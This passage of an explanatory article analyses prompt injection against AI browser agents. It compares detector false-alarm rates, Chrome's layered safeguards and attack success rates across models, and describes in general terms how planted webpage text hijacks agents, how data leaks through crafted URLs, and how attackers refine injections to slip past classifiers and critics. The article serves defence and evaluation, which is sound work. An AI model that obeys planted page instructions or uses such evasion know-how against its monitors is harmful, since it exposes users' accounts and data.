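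F1 also depends on how common attacks are. About half the pages in the benchmark's test set contain an attack, but hardly any pages on the web do. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, a million pages would contain 100, of which the detector would catch 84. At 19 false alarms per 1,000 harmless pages, it would also raise about 19,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Ordinary pages are probably less confusing than the benchmark's, which would reduce false alarms, but when attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate must be extremely low for most alarms to be real.

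*BrowseSafe++*, a later benchmark from Perplexity, draws on pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the researchers added others that matched suspicious phrases. Three language models then checked the pages and confirmed an injection on 58,036. Even if all 58,036 were among the flagged pages, only about one flag in ten was right. Perplexity may have accepted so many false alarms deliberately, since a missed attack can harm a user more than an interrupted task.

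Those 58,036 pages are also much better evidence that people are already planting instructions on live websites than the researchers' demonstrations are. The benchmark does not show that any of the pages harmed a user, and some may be security researchers' own tests. Most of the injections in the benchmark come from these pages, and when the researchers replayed a sample unchanged, the injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks.

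*BrowseSafe++* also tests newer models as detectors. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models but flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but its published scores imply it missed more than a fifth of the attacks, compared with 3% to 4% for Astra. Perplexity's new small detector flagged 1.35% of harmless pages when given their full code and up to 7.4% when given simplified versions. It had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

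A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had identified it as an attack in a separate test. Prompting the agent's model to watch for injections is therefore a poor substitute for a separate check that can block a page.

BrowseSafe surrounds its detector with several such checks and precautions:

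- **Marked tools:** Perplexity marks every tool that can bring in outside content, such as webpages, emails or calendar entries. Using one triggers a scan.
- **Raw content:** The detector reads the original text because an injection may already have influenced an AI summary of it.
- **Parallel scanning:** The detector works while the agent plans its next step. It splits long pages into pieces, and an alarm about one piece blocks the whole page.
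- **Second opinion:** A slower, more capable model examines uncertain cases.
- **Replacement:** If the detector finds an attack, the agent receives a short notice in place of the page, without the attacker's words.

CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats* reports that Perplexity restricts what tools may do and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions.

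The detector was weakest against instructions hidden in places that the researchers had left out of its training, where its F1 fell to 0.788. An attacker can look for such places. BrowseSafe also did not handle images, so it offered no defence against the screenshot attack that Brave had published a month earlier. Perplexity's newer detectors include one for screenshots, with an F1 of 0.933 and false alarms on 6% of harmless pages.

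### Fixed limits and Google's design for Chrome

Training and detection lower the odds that an attack succeeds. A fixed limit is a rule in ordinary code that removes an ability from the agent, regardless of the model's output. Examples are Perplexity's block on local files and the rule that kept Atlas from pressing Amazon's final purchase button. An attacker cannot lift such a limit by manipulating the model, but can look for a case that it doesn't cover.

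Google combined both approaches in a design for Chrome's agent that it published on 8 December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes these safeguards, among others:

| Safeguard | Decision made by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| List of sensitive sites | Code | Chrome asks the user before the agent opens, for example, a banking or medical site |
| Password protection | Code | The model cannot read stored passwords, and the user must approve a login with them |
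| Address check | Code | The agent can open an address that the model has written only if it is a known public one |
| Origin sets | A model selects sites, and the browser enforces the selection | The agent can use only sites that are relevant to the task |
| User Alignment Critic | A separate model | Chrome rejects actions that do not serve the user's request |
| Injection classifier | A separate model | Chrome blocks actions that result from planted instructions it has detected |

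The address check blocks a method that many of the demonstrations used, which was to add stolen data to the end of a web address. An address containing someone's login code is not publicly known, so Chrome should refuse to open it.

Origin sets extend the idea of the same-origin policy to the agent. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. For a shopping task, a recipe site could be on the first list and a grocery shop on the second. The user's webmail would be on neither, so a planted instruction to open it should fail.

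This limit is only partly fixed, because a model decides which sites are relevant. Google keeps webpage text away from both that model and the critic, so an attacker's text cannot reach either one directly. But both evaluate proposals from a planning model that has read that text, and a harmful step that looks relevant could still get through. Google Cloud promises that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" when an attack tries to hijack the agent, while Parker more cautiously calls it one layer among several.

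Google's first version tracked the sites where the agent could act, but not those it could only read. This is consistent with the University of Washington's finding in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other sites. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Origin sets also offer little protection when the sensitive site is part of the task, such as when someone asks the agent to deal with their email.

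### The newest attack success rates

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for agents in browsers. After reporting an attack success rate of 11.2% in August 2025, it tested several models against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. In its account of its prompt injection defences, Anthropic reports that 7.6% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with the safeguards then in use, and 1.4% with improved ones. The rate for the older Sonnet 4 fell by a similar proportion, from 10.7% to 2.0%, so most of the gain came from safeguards outside the model. These are percentages of all attacks, and the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

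In May 2026, Anthropic had professional testers attack the Opus 4.8 agent in 129 web environments kept out of the model's training. VentureBeat's headline gives a hijacking rate of 31% before safeguards engaged. In July, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that its evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise specified, so the two figures probably measure different things.

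Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were independent trials, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.3%. The Decoder does not report how many attempts the attackers had in each scenario. Some attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in a test by the security firm Gray Swan that was not specific to browsers.

The table's results for OpenAI's and Google's models come from rivals. Anthropic published the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Perplexity researchers tested Gemini. Google says in its design post that its engineers track attack success rates, but the post doesn't include any.

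| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browsing tasks, revised attacks | Up to 64 | 30.66% | *BrowseSafe++* |
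| GPT-5.5 | Browsing tasks, revised attacks | Up to 64 | 65.23% | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Browsing tasks, revised attacks | Up to 64 | 92.87% | *BrowseSafe++* |

Attack success rates vary widely between tests. Attackers beat Sonnet 5 in 5.9% of cases within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, and in 30.66% within 64 attempts in Perplexity's. Opus 5 has not been tested against Perplexity's revised attacks, so its low rates may not hold there. TechRepublic reported gains against prompt injection in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, but Gray Swan measured almost no difference between Sol and GPT-5.5, at 20.0% and 20.8%.

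### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. If the rate is cut to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%. That reduction helps more if attempts are slow or expensive than if a program can generate a thousand variations overnight.

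Real attempts are not independent. The next table compares what testers found over many attempts with what the formula predicts from the measured rate for one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
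|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 5, *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5, *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.23% |

The formula usually overestimates how often attacks succeed, because some situations are harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, every attack works in the same 5% of situations and none works in the rest, so the success rate is 5% whether the attacker tries once or a hundred times. Sending the same text to the same model again also does little to raise the success rate, since the model will probably respond similarly.

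For GPT-5.5, however, the formula greatly underestimates how often attacks succeed. The attacker in that test revised each injection, so later attempts were more likely to work than the first. A low success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent resists an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

Defenders can make it harder for attackers to learn from repeated attempts. Safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A developer that watches for repeated failures can also block an attacker before the 200th attempt. But an attacker can practise in many small sessions, or on a model running on their own computer, and when an attack works on one model, a version of it often works on others. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, 284 of the 1,024 tasks ended in a successful attack against all seven models, though the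 researchers developed the attack wording separately for each model.

### Whether any remaining risk is acceptable

Willison (2025), like Vardanyan, considers even a 1% failure rate too high. He bases this on a comparison with SQL injection. A programmer who makes a mistake with the standard protection against SQL injection can correct it and be fully protected again, but retraining a model to resist a newly found prompt injection does not make it completely secure.

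OpenAI's comparison with online scams works best for payments. A bank can cap a payment, hold it for a day or refund the customer, so it can plan for a small rate of fraud. The comparison works less well for email, because a leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the message.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out its position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, agrees with Willison that the protection against SQL injection has no equivalent for prompt injection, and with OpenAI that organisations will have to manage a lasting risk. But he adds a condition missing from OpenAI's comparison: if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

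David C recommends assuming that a successful attacker can use every tool the model can use. For a browser agent, this means assuming the attacker has access to every site where the user is logged in. A low attack success rate makes this less likely but doesn't reduce the harm a successful attack could do.

He therefore emphasizes fixed safeguards more than keeping malicious text away from the model. He is drawn to a rule that gives a model only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could, which would have prevented the resignation letter. But the rule would also stop the agent from handling much of the user's correspondence, so following it strictly would mean giving up some of what makes these browsers attractive.

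David C still sees value in training and in marking outside text, as long as nobody mistakes them for a complete defence. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and he recommends logging failed actions because an attacker will probably need several attempts to perfect an attack. He worries that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection, where break-ins continued for a decade before safer defaults became normal.

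### Advice to users and the products that replaced Atlas

In its December post, OpenAI repeated its advice to use logged-out mode when a task does not require an account. When a task does require one, users could sign in only to the sites it needs. This is useful because an agent hijacked by prompt injection cannot read an inbox that the user has not signed in to. OpenAI also repeated its advice to keep tasks narrow and asked users to check the details before confirming an action.

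The risks these recommendations address continued after Atlas ended in August 2026, because the browser in the new ChatGPT desktop app can also log in to accounts. OpenAI says its later protections cover the app, but this assurance does not specify which accounts the agent can reach or when it will ask before acting.

Atlas's launch warnings do not reliably describe the new app. OpenAI had said that the Atlas agent could not download files, but The Next Web reports that the new app's browser can. If the app's agent can download files without asking, it could be open to an attack like Guardio's fake CAPTCHA, which made Comet download a file. Atlas's download restriction had ruled out that kind of attack.
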